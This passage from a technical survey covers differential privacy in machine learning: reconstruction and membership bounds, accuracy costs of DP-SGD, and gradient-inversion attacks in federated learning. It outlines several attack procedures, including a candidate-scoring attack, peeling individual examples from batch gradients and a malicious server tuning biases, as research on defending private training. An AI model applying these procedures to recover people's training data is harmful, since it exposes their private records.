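Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, start from the amount of information that training reveals about a secret with M possible values. Identifying one of M equally likely values takes log M units of information. If training reveals less, Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, gives a minimum error rate for the attacker. They conclude that the tolerable ε grows with log M. In their example, ε = 1 for membership corresponds to ε of about 23 for a secret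 with 10¹⁰ values.

That comparison shows how the tolerance scales, but it does not show that 23 is a safe setting. Once the information revealed reaches log M, Fano's inequality no longer rules out a perfect attack. Their ε is also a Rényi measure of average privacy loss, which is much smaller than the ε of a privacy budget for the same noise. With Gaussian noise, 23 corresponds to μ = 6.8, and by the formula above an attacker could find the ten-digit number up to 66% of the time.

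Hayes and colleagues compared their own bound with one based on Fano's inequality for a single full-batch step with σ = 1 and ten candidates. Both bounds limit the attacker's advantage, which runs from 0 for a blind guess to 1 for certain success. Fano's inequality limits it to 0.59, or to 0.40 if the mutual information is estimated directly, and their own bound limits it to 0.32.

The success rate for exact matches is a better measure for number plates than for faces, because even a blurred likeness of a face may do harm. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, instead give a lower bound on the average squared error of a reconstruction. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the bound is 1/(4(e^ε − 1)), where ε here is the Rényi cost at order 2. This is fairly high at ε = 1 (0.15) but only 0.00001 at ε = 10. Bourne and Allison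 add that error bounds of this type apply only to unbiased attacks, so they don't cover attackers who use what they know about typical images.

Bourne and Allison's own lower bound on reconstruction error holds for any attacker who observes the whole training run, even one who knows the full population the records come from. They calculate the most information training can reveal about a record, using only the sampling rates and noise multipliers, and estimate from sample data how unpredictable the records are to begin with. They combine the two into a minimum error using rate-distortion theory, which gives the smallest possible error for a description of limited length. The result is a ratio, where 1 means the attacker does no better than by submitting the average image.

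The lower bound on reconstruction error stays above zero on four image datasets, even for some budgets with ε above 10. A developer can also choose how to measure error, for example by differences in one region of the picture or by LPIPS, which measures visual similarity using a neural network's features. But the guarantee is an average over the population, so a few badly exposed people could go unnoticed among many well-protected ones.

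### An attack that nearly reaches the bound

An upper limit is more useful if someone can show that attackers come close to it. Hayes and colleagues built an attack for this purpose. Their attacker has a list of candidates, one of which is the target, and sees every noisy gradient. The attack runs as follows:

1. At each step, subtract the gradients of all the known records from the noisy gradient.
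2. Compute the clipped gradient that each candidate would have produced at that step, and take its inner product with what is left.
3. Add up each candidate's products over all the steps and pick the candidate with the highest total.

If every gradient has length C, the true candidate scores C² per step on average, and a candidate with an unrelated gradient scores about zero. The noise in each step's score has standard deviation σC². After T steps, the true candidate's lead is therefore √T/σ standard deviations, which equals μ, so the attack extracts essentially everything the bound allows.

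They tested it on CIFAR-10 by fine-tuning the last layer of a large image network on 500 pictures for 100 full-batch steps, with ten candidates. The attack's success rate was very close to the bound at ε = 1, 10 and 100, whereas the older bound from Balle and colleagues was already trivial at ε = 10. On MNIST digits, the attack and bound stayed fairly close for ε below 10 and up to about 1,000 candidates, but the gap widened for larger values. Increasing the network from about 8,000 to 800,000 parameters made almost no difference to the attack.

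The attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker already knows. When the attacker did not subtract the known gradients, the attack still worked fairly well with four other records in the training set, but with 128 it did no better than chance. Without a list of candidates, a version of the gradient-matching attack started to succeed only at ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. So a bound that is nearly exact for an attacker with a list of candidates can greatly overstate the danger from an attacker who starts with no information, and a developer rarely knows which of the two to expect.

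### Equal ε, unequal risk

Hayes and colleagues then trained MNIST models for 100 steps at a fixed budget of ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, varying the sampling rate and adjusting σ each time to stay within the budget. An attacker guessing blindly among ten candidates would succeed 10% of the time.

| Sampling rate q | Upper bound on success | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 20% | about 15% |
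| 0.99 | about 35% | about 32% |

Part of the reason is that at q = 0.01 a record has a 37% chance of entering none of the 100 batches, in which case the attacker can only guess. But ε and δ must also cover the runs in which the record does enter, even if those runs are rare. The same pair (4, 10⁻⁵) can therefore describe a training procedure that leaks moderately on every run and one that often leaks nothing.

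Kaissis and colleagues traced the reconstruction bounds' dependence on q to the use of a single (ε, δ) pair, since the runs they compared shared only one point on their (ε, δ) curves. When they repeated the comparison with 10,000 steps, the curves for q = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 coincided, and so did the bounds. In long runs, many small, independent leaks add up to something close to a bell curve, which a single (ε, δ) pair is enough to determine. The dependence on q is therefore mainly a problem for short runs, or for runs in which a record is used only a few times.

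How well a given ε protects against reconstruction can also depend on the type of noise. In *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning*, Biswas, Dras and colleagues (2025) compared Gaussian noise with von Mises–Fisher noise, which randomly changes the gradient's direction but keeps its length. At equal Rényi guarantees, Gaussian noise gave more accurate models and von Mises–Fisher noise gave better protection against reconstruction. They recommend measuring Bayes' capacity instead, which is the largest factor by which seeing the output can increase an attacker's chance of guessing the input. In their experiments, it tracked the success of a gradient-matching attack better than ε and δ did.

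ε alone therefore does not determine the risk of reconstruction. For ordinary DP-SGD over thousands of steps, though, the most important missing number is κ. In the table of Gaussian bounds above, the row for ε = 10 runs from 0.0006% to 98% with no change in the training at all. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) defends ε on the ground that researchers have by now linked many budgets to the measured success of membership and reconstruction attacks. Those links still require a statement of what the attacker knew at the start.

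### What the bounds imply for noise schedules

The full-batch formula depends on the noise schedule only through the sum of 1/σₜ², which is twice the total privacy charge. Kaissis and colleagues state the formula for unequal steps in this form. For an observer who sees the whole run, all full-batch schedules with the same total charge therefore give the same worst-case bound for every possible secret, whether the noise starts heavy and ends light or the reverse.

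For a single-step observer, the sum has only one term:

γ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + 1/σₜ).

This bound depends on which step the observer sees. The next table compares three ways of dividing a total budget of μ = 1 across 100 full-batch steps, with the number plate as the secret.

| Schedule | Whole-run observer | Observer of the noisiest step | Observer of the least noisy step |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 10 throughout | 0.33% | 0.015% | 0.015% |
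| σ = 20 for 50 steps, then 7.6 for 50 | 0.33% | 0.012% | 0.017% |
| σ = 20 for 99 steps, then 1.15 for one | 0.33% | 0.012% | 0.22% |

In the last schedule, the worst single step leaks most of what the whole run leaks. An experiment that attacks only an early, noisy step would find this schedule slightly safer than constant noise, while one that attacks only the final step would find it about fifteen times worse. Neither result measures what an observer of the whole run, such as a server that stores every noisy update, could learn.

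Random sampling complicates this in two ways. For the observer of one step, the target is absent with probability 1 − q, so the bound becomes a weighted average,

γ ≤ (1 − q)κ + q·Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + 1/σₜ).

At q = 0.01, even the step with σ = 1.15 reveals the plate with a probability of only 0.012%. If the attacker learns that the target was in the batch, the full-batch bound applies again.

For an observer who sees the whole run, sampling makes lightly noised steps use a disproportionate share of the privacy budget. In the long-run approximation, step t contributes q²(e^(1/σₜ²) − 1) to μ², which grows faster than 1/σₜ². With full batches, two steps at σ = 2 add the same amount to μ² as one at 3 and one at 1.6, but with sampling the uneven pair adds 4% more. Replacing two steps at σ = 1 with one at 0.8 and one at 1.5 raises the sampled total by about 26%. A developer who wants to compare schedules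 fairly must therefore run the accountant on each complete schedule. Once the sampled totals match, long runs again have nearly the same bound. Short runs, or runs with a few very lightly noised steps, can still differ, as the experiment on sampling rates showed.

All of these bounds assume that the target's gradient has the full length C at every step. If its length at step t is at most cₜ, the sum becomes

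μ² = Σ (cₜ / (Cσₜ))²,

and the order of the noise starts to matter. Suppose the target's gradients have length C for the first 50 steps and C/2 for the last 50, as might happen when the model gradually learns the example. Constant noise of σ = 10 then has a bound of 0.17% for the plate. Going from σ = 20 down to 7.6 halfway lowers it to 0.09%, and the reverse order raises it to 0.28%. Light noise does less harm when there is less to hide.

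Hayes and colleagues found signs that training examples are harder to reconstruct when their gradients are shorter than the clipping threshold C. With C = 0.1, training clipped every gradient and their attack matched the theoretical bound on reconstruction success. With C = 1, the average gradient length fell from 0.9 at ε = 1 to 0.5 at ε = 40, and the attack fell short of the bound. They believe the lower success reflects a real gain in privacy rather than a weak attack. However, developers cannot promise this gain for every record, because a rare or mislabelled example that the model never learns may keep a long gradient throughout training. Such unusual records are often the ones that most need protection. The gain also disappears if the developer lowers C as the gradients shrink, because the gradients then reach the threshold again.

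### Is a large ε enough against reconstruction?

If only reconstruction matters, the bounds seem to permit far larger budgets than the usual advice. Balle and colleagues prove a general version of this claim. If the attacker knows only that the target is a d-dimensional vector of length at most 1, a blind guess has chance κ = η^d of landing within distance η of it. For an image with 784 pixels and η = 0.5, κ is about 10⁻²³⁶. Even at ε = 500, the simple bound κ·e^ε is only about 10⁻¹⁹. In their experiments, large values of ε still stopped their reconstruction attack on MNIST, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Larger budgets are useful because they can make models much more accurate. The CIFAR-10 models of Hayes and colleagues reached 89% accuracy at ε = 10 and only 62% at ε = 1.

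The weak point of the argument is κ. An attacker who knows what faces or digits look like starts from a much better guess than the argument assumes, because real images are not random points in a ball. The secret may also be only a small part of the record, such as the number plate in a photograph, which has 10,000 possible values, or the presence of a passenger, which has two. At ε = 10, the Gaussian bound allows an attacker to answer a yes-or-no question correctly 98% of the time when both answers are equally likely beforehand. Membership in the training data is a question of this kind, so a developer who picks ε only to prevent full reconstruction may leave membership almost unprotected.

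Balle and colleagues also prove a converse, that training must satisfy differential privacy if it resists exact reconstruction for every pair of possible records, even by attackers who have narrowed the target down to two candidates with suitable odds. Protection against reconstruction alone sacrifices less accuracy only because it assumes that attackers know less.

Moderate budgets can sometimes protect attributes with few values. Guo and colleagues studied a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin from patients' data, including a gene with three variants. The most common variant occurs in 37% of patients. With noise corresponding to ε of about 2, their bound limits an attacker to guessing a patient's variant correctly about 43% of the time, and the model's predictions remained satisfactory. The model was linear, with noise added to its final weights, and the bound relied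 on one patient's gene having little effect on those weights.

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) shows that one formula bounds all three risks. Let f(α) be the lowest miss rate that a membership test can achieve with a false alarm rate of α. An attack with blind-guess probability κ then succeeds with probability at most 1 − f(κ). A developer can insert a specific κ, or avoid choosing one by taking the largest gap between 1 − f(κ) and κ over all values of κ, which limits how much any attacker can improve on blind guessing.

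For the state-level release of the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, an analysis based on ε and δ limits an attacker's gain over a blind guess only to something above 99 percentage points. A Rényi analysis lowers that limit to 73 points, and a tighter formula lowers it to 52. In a test on sentiment classification with the language model GPT-2, the worst-case gain was capped at 15 points. The tighter formula needed about 20% less noise than the Rényi analysis to meet that cap, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%. With plain Gaussian noise and δ = 10⁻⁵, a 15-point cap corresponds to ε of about 1.5, so protection that holds whatever the attacker knows still requires a small budget.

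Kulynych and colleagues warn that a developer could choose an unrealistically low κ to make a release look safe. A high κ can also mislead. For a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, they report that the census release adds less than 0.001 points to an attacker's success. But guessing "healthy" for everybody is already right 99.99% of the time, so no attack could add more than 0.01 points. The reported figure does not show whether an attacker could identify the few people who are ill.

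The case for large ε assumes that reconstruction can be stopped with almost no loss of accuracy, but this depends on having plenty of data. *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime* (Maciazek and Allison, 2025) tested an attack on image classifiers that had learned their final task from only 10 to 40 pictures. The attacker saw only the finished model and knew what kind of data the training pictures came from, but none of the pictures themselves. Noise strong enough to stop the attack lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points.

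They also object to success rates reported without false alarm rates. An attacker who only needs to recover any one of N training records can submit the same plausible picture every time. If κ is the chance that this picture resembles a given record, it will resemble at least one with probability 1 − (1 − κ)^N. With κ = 1% and 500 records, this is 99.3%, although the attacker has learned nothing from the model. They therefore count how often a reconstruction also matches a picture from a fresh dataset the model never saw. With this false alarm rate held at 1%, their attack recovered a training picture from 43% of digit classifiers trained without differential privacy on ten pictures, and from 5% of those trained on forty.

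## Training experiments: how much accuracy a fixed budget costs

At ε = 1, the measured accuracy loss from private training ranges from less than two percentage points to 32. The loss depends on how much private data the developer had, what the network had already learned from public data, and which non-private model served as the comparison.

### Results up to 2022

Abadi and colleagues set the first widely used benchmark on CIFAR-10 in 2016. They took a small convolutional network with early layers pretrained on CIFAR-100, trained the rest with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and reached 73% accuracy. The same network reached about 80% when trained without differential privacy.

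Tramèr and Boneh's 2021 paper, *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, then showed that much simpler models could compete. It replaced the learned early layers with a ScatterNet, a fixed set of hand-designed filters. These filters need no training, so they use none of the privacy budget. A small network on top of the ScatterNet reached 69.3% accuracy at ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵ without public data.

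Deep networks regained the lead in 2022 with *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, by De, Berrada and colleagues. They used much larger batches, averaged each image's gradient over several altered copies before clipping, and averaged the weights during training. They also replaced batch normalisation, which mixes information between images and so makes it impossible to bound any one image's effect. These changes, together with rescaling the convolutional weights, raised validation accuracy from 50.8% to 79.7%. Their test results with wide residual networks, all at δ = 10⁻⁵, were as follows.

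| CIFAR-10 accuracy | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 56.8% | 65.9% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 94.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.7% |

ImageNet is a public collection of over a million labelled photographs. Pretraining on it made a bigger difference than an eightfold increase in ε.

### The best results of 2025 and 2026

For training from scratch, the 2022 figures are still a common baseline. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with them and reports far higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 82.96% at ε = 1 and 88.17% at ε = 4 (δ = 10⁻⁵). However, the method treats the labels as public and protects only the images, so its ε is a weaker guarantee than the same ε in DP-SGD.

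*AdaDPIGU* (Zhang and Xie, 2025) also uses a weak baseline. It updates only the 60% of weights that seem most important and reaches 73.21% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4. Zhang and Xie point out that this beats their non-private model, which reached 71.12%. But De and colleagues had reached 73.5% at the same ε three years earlier, and good non-private models exceed 90%. The result is evidence that the non-private model was poor, and we can infer little from it about whether privacy reduces accuracy.

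*PLRV-O* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces Gaussian noise with Laplace noise whose scale is itself random. A vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with this noise reached 94.03% accuracy at ε ≈ 0.5, compared with 83.93% with Gaussian noise. RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on SST-2 to label film reviews as positive or negative, reached 92.20% at ε ≈ 0.2. With Gaussian noise it reached 50.25%, about the same as random guessing.

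It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the shape of the noise. De and colleagues had already reached 94.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 with Gaussian noise and a different network, so the settings of the Gaussian baseline may explain part of the ten-point gap. In *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a family of noise shapes between Laplace and Gaussian in DP-SGD and found that none did better than Gaussian. The randomised noise of Yang and colleagues lies outside that family, so the two results do not contradict each other. Independent replication would help, but *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that the reproducibility of private training has received little attention.

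CIFAR-10 consists of images of everyday objects such as cars and frogs, which are rarely sensitive. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, therefore tested the established methods on two medical datasets. CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays, and EyePACS has 35,126 retinal photographs for training. The researchers measured performance by AUC, which is roughly the chance that a model ranks an image with the disease above one without it, so guessing gives 50%. They set δ to 10⁻⁶ for CheXpert and 10⁻⁵ for EyePACS.

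| Dataset and model | Public pretraining | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, wide residual network | None | 76.9% | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| CheXpert, wide residual network | ImageNet | 78.5% | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| CheXpert, small network on frozen ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 80.6% | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| EyePACS, wide residual network | None | 55.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| EyePACS, wide residual network | ImageNet | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% |
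| EyePACS, small network on frozen ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 65.5% | 72.3% | 73.4% |

ViT-G/14 is a large vision transformer pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images. In the third row, privacy at ε = 8 barely lowers the score. But freezing the transformer had already limited what the model could learn, and the score at ε = 8 is 11 points below the 93.7% of the best non-private model for CheXpert. The best private result that Mokhtari and colleagues list comes from Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), who pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and reached 86.3% at ε = 1 and 89.2% at ε = 8. Those scores are 7.4 and 4.5 points below the best non-private model. The gap is much wider on EyePACS, where the best non-private score is 95.1%.

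These budgets apply to individual images. CheXpert has about 3.5 X-rays per patient on average, so a patient's protection is weaker than the stated ε suggests.

### One curve in full

Hayes and colleagues give enough detail about their CIFAR-10 experiment from the previous section to explain its whole accuracy curve. They took a 28-layer wide residual network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned its last layer on 500 images for 100 full-batch steps, with C = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They chose the best learning rate separately for each ε.

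The middle columns below are calculated from these settings. The noise multiplier comes from the exact formula for Gaussian noise. The next column compares the length of the noise in one step with the longest signal that clipping allows, given the 6,410 weights in the last layer.

| ε | σ | Noise relative to longest possible signal | Accuracy | Loss from privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 6.0 | 61.88% | 32.0 points |
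| 10 | 5.0 | 0.80 | 89.09% | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 91.27% | 2.6 points |
| No privacy | 0 | 0 | 93.91% | – |

Raising ε from 1 to 10 increases accuracy by 27 points, while raising it from 10 to 100 adds only two more. One reason is that the first increase divides the noise, σ, by 7.5 and the second divides it by 5.3.

The larger reason is that a classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Noise in the weights shifts these scores at random, but an image's predicted label changes only if the shift is larger than the top class's lead. At ε = 1, the shifts are large enough to change many labels even when that lead is large. At ε = 10, they mostly affect images where the lead is small, so reducing the noise further corrects few additional labels.

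Noise may account for little of the final 2.6 points. Clipping and the limit of 100 steps could also be responsible, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

Under the Gaussian reconstruction bound from the previous section, an attacker who sees every training step has at most a 0.03% chance of finding a four-digit number plate at ε = 1, and at most about a 4% chance at ε = 10. At ε = 100, the bound is practically 100%. Raising ε from 10 to 100 therefore gains two points of accuracy but removes the guarantee for this kind of secret.

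The curve is this steep because the training set is so small. De and colleagues used the same kind of last-layer fine-tuning on a far larger share of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and reached 94.2% accuracy at ε = 8.

### Noise, clipping and the number of useful steps

Noise is random and partly averages out over many steps, but clipping causes a systematic error that does not. Suppose nine examples have a gradient of +1 for one weight and a tenth has a gradient of −12. The true average is −0.3, so the weight should go up. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, clipping shrinks the tenth gradient to −1, the average becomes +0.8, and the weight goes down. Repeating the step, or using ten times as many examples in the same proportions, gives the same wrong direction.

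The harm from clipping depends on how the gradients are distributed. Chen and colleagues showed in 2020 that clipping does little harm when gradients scatter symmetrically around their average, because the errors on either side cancel. Raising the clipping threshold C reduces the bias but adds noise, so the best C minimizes the combined error. Mokhtari and colleagues searched for it among values from 0.001 to 10.

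Kim and Fan distinguish clipping bias from the systematic error that arises when an optimiser applies a nonlinear operation to the noisy gradient. Adam, the most popular optimiser for language models, keeps a running average of each coordinate's squared gradient and takes smaller steps where this average is large. Noise with standard deviation ν averages to zero, but its square averages to ν². The noise therefore raises Adam's running average by ν² on average, which shrinks its steps. Since ν is public, an optimiser can subtract ν² without using any of the privacy budget. Kim and Fan derive a similar correction for Muon, an optimiser that transforms whole matrices of weights at once. They stress that no such correction restores what clipping has removed.

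The remaining accuracy loss comes from stopping early. Under a fixed budget, each extra step requires more noise at every step, so private training often has to stop while non-private training would still be improving. In *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy*, Hussain and Fang (2025) trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for up to 5,000 full-batch steps, with C = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Private training generally stayed out of the steeply curved regions of the loss function that ordinary training reaches, and it converged more slowly. They report results only for ε = 16, 32 and 64 because training at smaller budgets was too slow for their computers.

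### Scaling laws for private language models

Developers of language models use scaling laws to predict how the loss falls as they add weights, data and computation. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out such laws for private training. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million weights. The training text had about 3.3 billion words, and each person contributed one sequence of 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

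Training a separate model for every combination of ε, dataset size and batch size would have been far too expensive. They instead assumed that all three affect the loss through a single number, the per-coordinate noise σ/B for batch size B (with C = 1), which they call the noise-batch ratio. Their method has three steps:

1. Train each model at 18 noise levels and without noise, always with batches of 1,024, and record the loss along the way.
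2. Fit a smooth function that gives the loss for any model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio.
3. For a given budget (they set δ = 10⁻⁸), dataset and amount of computation, let a privacy accountant work out the noise-batch ratio of every possible plan, and pick the plan with the lowest predicted loss.

Privacy accounting alone is enough to explain why private training favours large batches. When B is small, σ stays near the lowest value that gives any useful privacy, so doubling the batch almost halves the noise-batch ratio. Once B exceeds roughly N√(ε/T), for N people and T steps, σ has to grow as fast as B to offset the higher sampling rate, and the ratio stops improving. With ten million people and 16,000 steps, this threshold is about 79,000 examples per batch at ε = 1 and about 250,000 at ε = 10.

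Large batches use a lot of computation, which leaves less for the model. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million weights; under the usual non-private scaling laws, it would have about 10 billion. For ε between 1 and 10, a good training plan uses between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per weight, compared with the non-private rule of thumb of 20.

McKenna and colleagues compared three training plans that used equal computation on data from ten million people. The first, which was close to the recommendation for non-private training, trained a model of 335 million weights with batches of 1,295 and did very badly at most privacy budgets. The other two trained models of 41 million and 4.5 million weights, with batches of about 16,000 and 283,000 respectively. An optimised plan matched the best of the three with a fifth of the computation.

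Unlike in ordinary training, more computation eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss reaches its minimum at about 10²⁰ operations and 114 million weights. Reducing the loss further requires data from more people or a larger ε, and increasing only one of them also brings diminishing returns. For a model with a billion weights, McKenna and colleagues suggest data from a billion people, ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

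These are predictions, mostly for batch sizes not tested by the researchers, who expect their method to understate the benefit of large batches. *VaultGemma* (2025) used the laws to guide the training of a model of that size, and reports a score of 11.2 on the trivia test TriviaQA, compared with 39.8 for the non-private Gemma 3 1B and 6.0 for GPT-2.

### When pretraining helps

A pretrained network already recognises edges, textures and shapes, so it only needs to learn from the private data which combinations belong to which class, and it can do so in fewer steps. This reduces the accuracy lost to privacy without changing ε or the noise formula.

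The benefit of pretraining on public images depends on how closely they resemble the private ones. CIFAR-10's objects resemble those in ImageNet, but chest X-rays do not. Mokhtari and colleagues trained a linear classifier on several kinds of fixed features. On CheXpert at ε = 1, the hand-designed filters of a ScatterNet gave an AUC of 77.4%, better than the 75.0% from a network pretrained on ImageNet. ViT-G/14 nearly matched the ScatterNet at ε = 1 (77.3%) and beat it at ε = 8 (80.4% against 78.3%). On EyePACS, however, ImageNet features beat the ScatterNet by eight points at ε = 1.

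Most of the training techniques that worked well for De and colleagues on CIFAR-10 had mixed effects on medical images at ε = 3. Raising the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096 helped in 80% of the CheXpert experiments but not on EyePACS, probably because EyePACS is one-sixth the size and, with the number of epochs fixed, larger batches left too few training steps. Training on several altered copies of each image generally helped on CheXpert but hurt on EyePACS.

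### Rare groups lose more

Average test accuracy can hide larger drops for some groups. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found that DP-SGD lowered accuracy most for classes and groups with few training examples. One of their models, which classified gender from photographs, was less accurate for darker-skinned faces even without private training, and DP-SGD widened the gap.

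Both parts of DP-SGD, clipping and noise, contribute to this. A model learns common cases first, so their gradients become short while those of unusual cases are still long. Clipping then mostly affects the unusual cases, like the tenth example above. Noise also affects small groups more. If a group makes up 1% of a dataset of 50,000, the model has to learn whatever is particular to that group from 500 records, but the noise is as large as for everyone else.

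Giving rare examples more weight, the usual remedy in ordinary training, does not work well in differentially private training. If the developer applies the weight before clipping, clipping largely undoes it. If the developer applies it after clipping, one person can change the gradient sum by more than the clipping bound C, so the noise has to increase to match.

Pretraining appears to help more. Berrada and colleagues found that their private medical classifiers, built from pretrained networks, did not have larger accuracy gaps between groups than non-private ones. This fits the explanation above, since a pretrained network has less to learn from each group's own records. The result is good evidence that privacy need not widen the gaps when models start from useful public features, but it does not extend to training from scratch. Most benchmarks, including that of Mokhtari and colleagues,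 report a single score for the whole test set, which cannot show gaps between groups.

### Costs and risks missing from the benchmarks

Published privacy budgets usually cover only the final training run, although the search for good settings also uses budget. Hayes and colleagues, for instance, tried a range of learning rates for every ε on their curve. Ten complete runs with the noise of their ε = 1 model would together use an ε of about 3.6, and ten at ε = 10 would use about 46. Private selection methods can reduce the budget used by the search, and developers can sometimes tune on public data instead. If they do neither, the accuracy in the table required a larger budget than the one listed beside it.

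Results from different years may also rest on different accountants, which is why Mokhtari and colleagues ask researchers to name the one they used.

The privacy budget does not protect the public data used for pretraining. McKenna and colleagues note that web-scale collections often include material that people never agreed to share, and a model fine-tuned at ε = 1 can still reveal material memorised during pretraining. A benchmark is also easier than the task it represents when its public and private images are similar. A hospital with an unusual type of scan should expect results closer to those on EyePACS than to those on CIFAR-10.

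Accuracy also does not show how much a model leaks. *DPMLBench* (2023) compared private training methods on accuracy and resistance to membership attacks. Methods that protect only the labels lost the least accuracy, but membership attacks worked well against them.

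## Attack experiments: what can be recovered from noisy gradients

Between 2019 and 2026, gradient-leakage attacks went from recovering a few small images approximately to recovering whole batches exactly. Almost all of this progress was on gradients without noise. Tests that add noise often add so little that ε is in the thousands or millions.

### From single images to whole batches

The gradient-matching attack of Zhu and colleagues worked on small batches and simple networks but performed poorly on images larger than 64 × 64 pixels. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues improved it by comparing only the directions of the two gradients and by favouring smooth images. Because clipping changes only a gradient's length, it does not weaken this improved attack when the batch holds one example.

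Larger batches mix several people's examples together. In 2023, Kariyappa and colleagues treated this as a cocktail party problem, in which a listener uses several microphones to separate the voices in a crowded room. Each neuron in a fully connected layer is like a microphone that records a different mixture of the same inputs. In an image network with convolutional layers, their Cocktail Party Attack first separates the features that enter the first fully connected layer, then searches for images with those features. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that the quality of such searches still falls sharply above 256 ImageNet images per batch.

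Analytic attacks replace most of the search with algebra. They exploit the common ReLU activation, which outputs zero whenever a neuron's input is negative, so an example that leaves a neuron at zero contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one example in the batch activates a neuron, dividing the neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient recovers that example exactly, as it would for a batch of one.

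*SPEAR* (2024) used the pattern of zeros to separate batches of up to about 25 examples, but its running time grew exponentially with the batch size. *SPEAR++* (2025) replaced SPEAR's random search with faster optimisation. With 1,000 neurons per layer, it recovered every tested batch of 65 CIFAR-10 images, 41% of the batches of 100 and none of the batches of 150. With 4,000 neurons per layer, it recovered every batch of 150.

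*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, from September 2026, borrows an idea from error-correcting codes:

1. Divide each neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient to get a candidate example.
2. Run the candidate through the network with every possible label. A real example reproduces the observed bias gradient exactly under its true label, while a mixture of examples does not.
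3. Subtract the gradients of all confirmed examples from the batch gradient.
4. Start again. A neuron that two examples activated may now have only one left.

The table gives the average share of a batch that a server recovers when it only observes. The network has two layers, 1,000 hidden neurons and random initial weights, and the gradients contain no noise.

| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
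|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| Smartphone motion data | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The cascade starts with unusual examples, because they activate neurons that other examples don't. In one batch of 256, it recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 examples in successive rounds before stalling. Most of these 61 examples were atypical. A malicious server can prevent such stalls by adjusting the neurons' biases, which raises recovery above 90% for batches of several hundred examples on many datasets.

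These results require a fully connected first layer, whereas most image networks begin with convolutions. The client must also send the gradient of a single batch, not the result of several local steps. *SPEAR++* relaxes the second condition and still recovers 92% of batches of size 150 after 15 local epochs, though by a looser standard of success.

### Diffusion models and text

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can repair a poor reconstruction. In *GUIDE*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) ran the Cocktail Party Attack on public images and collected about 106,000 pairs of reconstructions and originals. They trained a diffusion model and a convolutional network to turn the reconstructions into the originals, and blended the two outputs. They then cleaned reconstructions of private ImageNet images from batches of 4 to 256, using the image network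 VGG-16. The cleaned images looked closer to the originals at every batch size. Cleaning also saves computation, since 4,000 attack iterations followed by cleaning gave better results on one perceptual measure than 25,000 iterations without cleaning.

The attacker needs public images similar to the private ones. The cleaning model may also add details typical of such images but absent from the gradient. Earlier attacks used a diffusion model to guide the search itself, but Carletti and colleagues note that one recent example was tested only on single images.

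With text, an attacker can check a finite list of possibilities. In a language model, some gradients in the attention layers are combinations of the vectors that represent the input words. The DAGER attack (2024) keeps only the vocabulary words whose vectors fit the observed combination and assembles them into sequences. Noise prevents an exact fit, so TIGER (2026) measures how far candidates lie from the observed combinations in several layers, which makes it more robust to noise than DAGER. Text may also tolerate small errors better than images do, because an approximate word vector can still be closest to the right word.

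### What counts as a successful reconstruction

Researchers use several measures of image quality, and the choice can reverse a result. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the average squared pixel error:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / mean squared error), for pixel values between 0 and 1.

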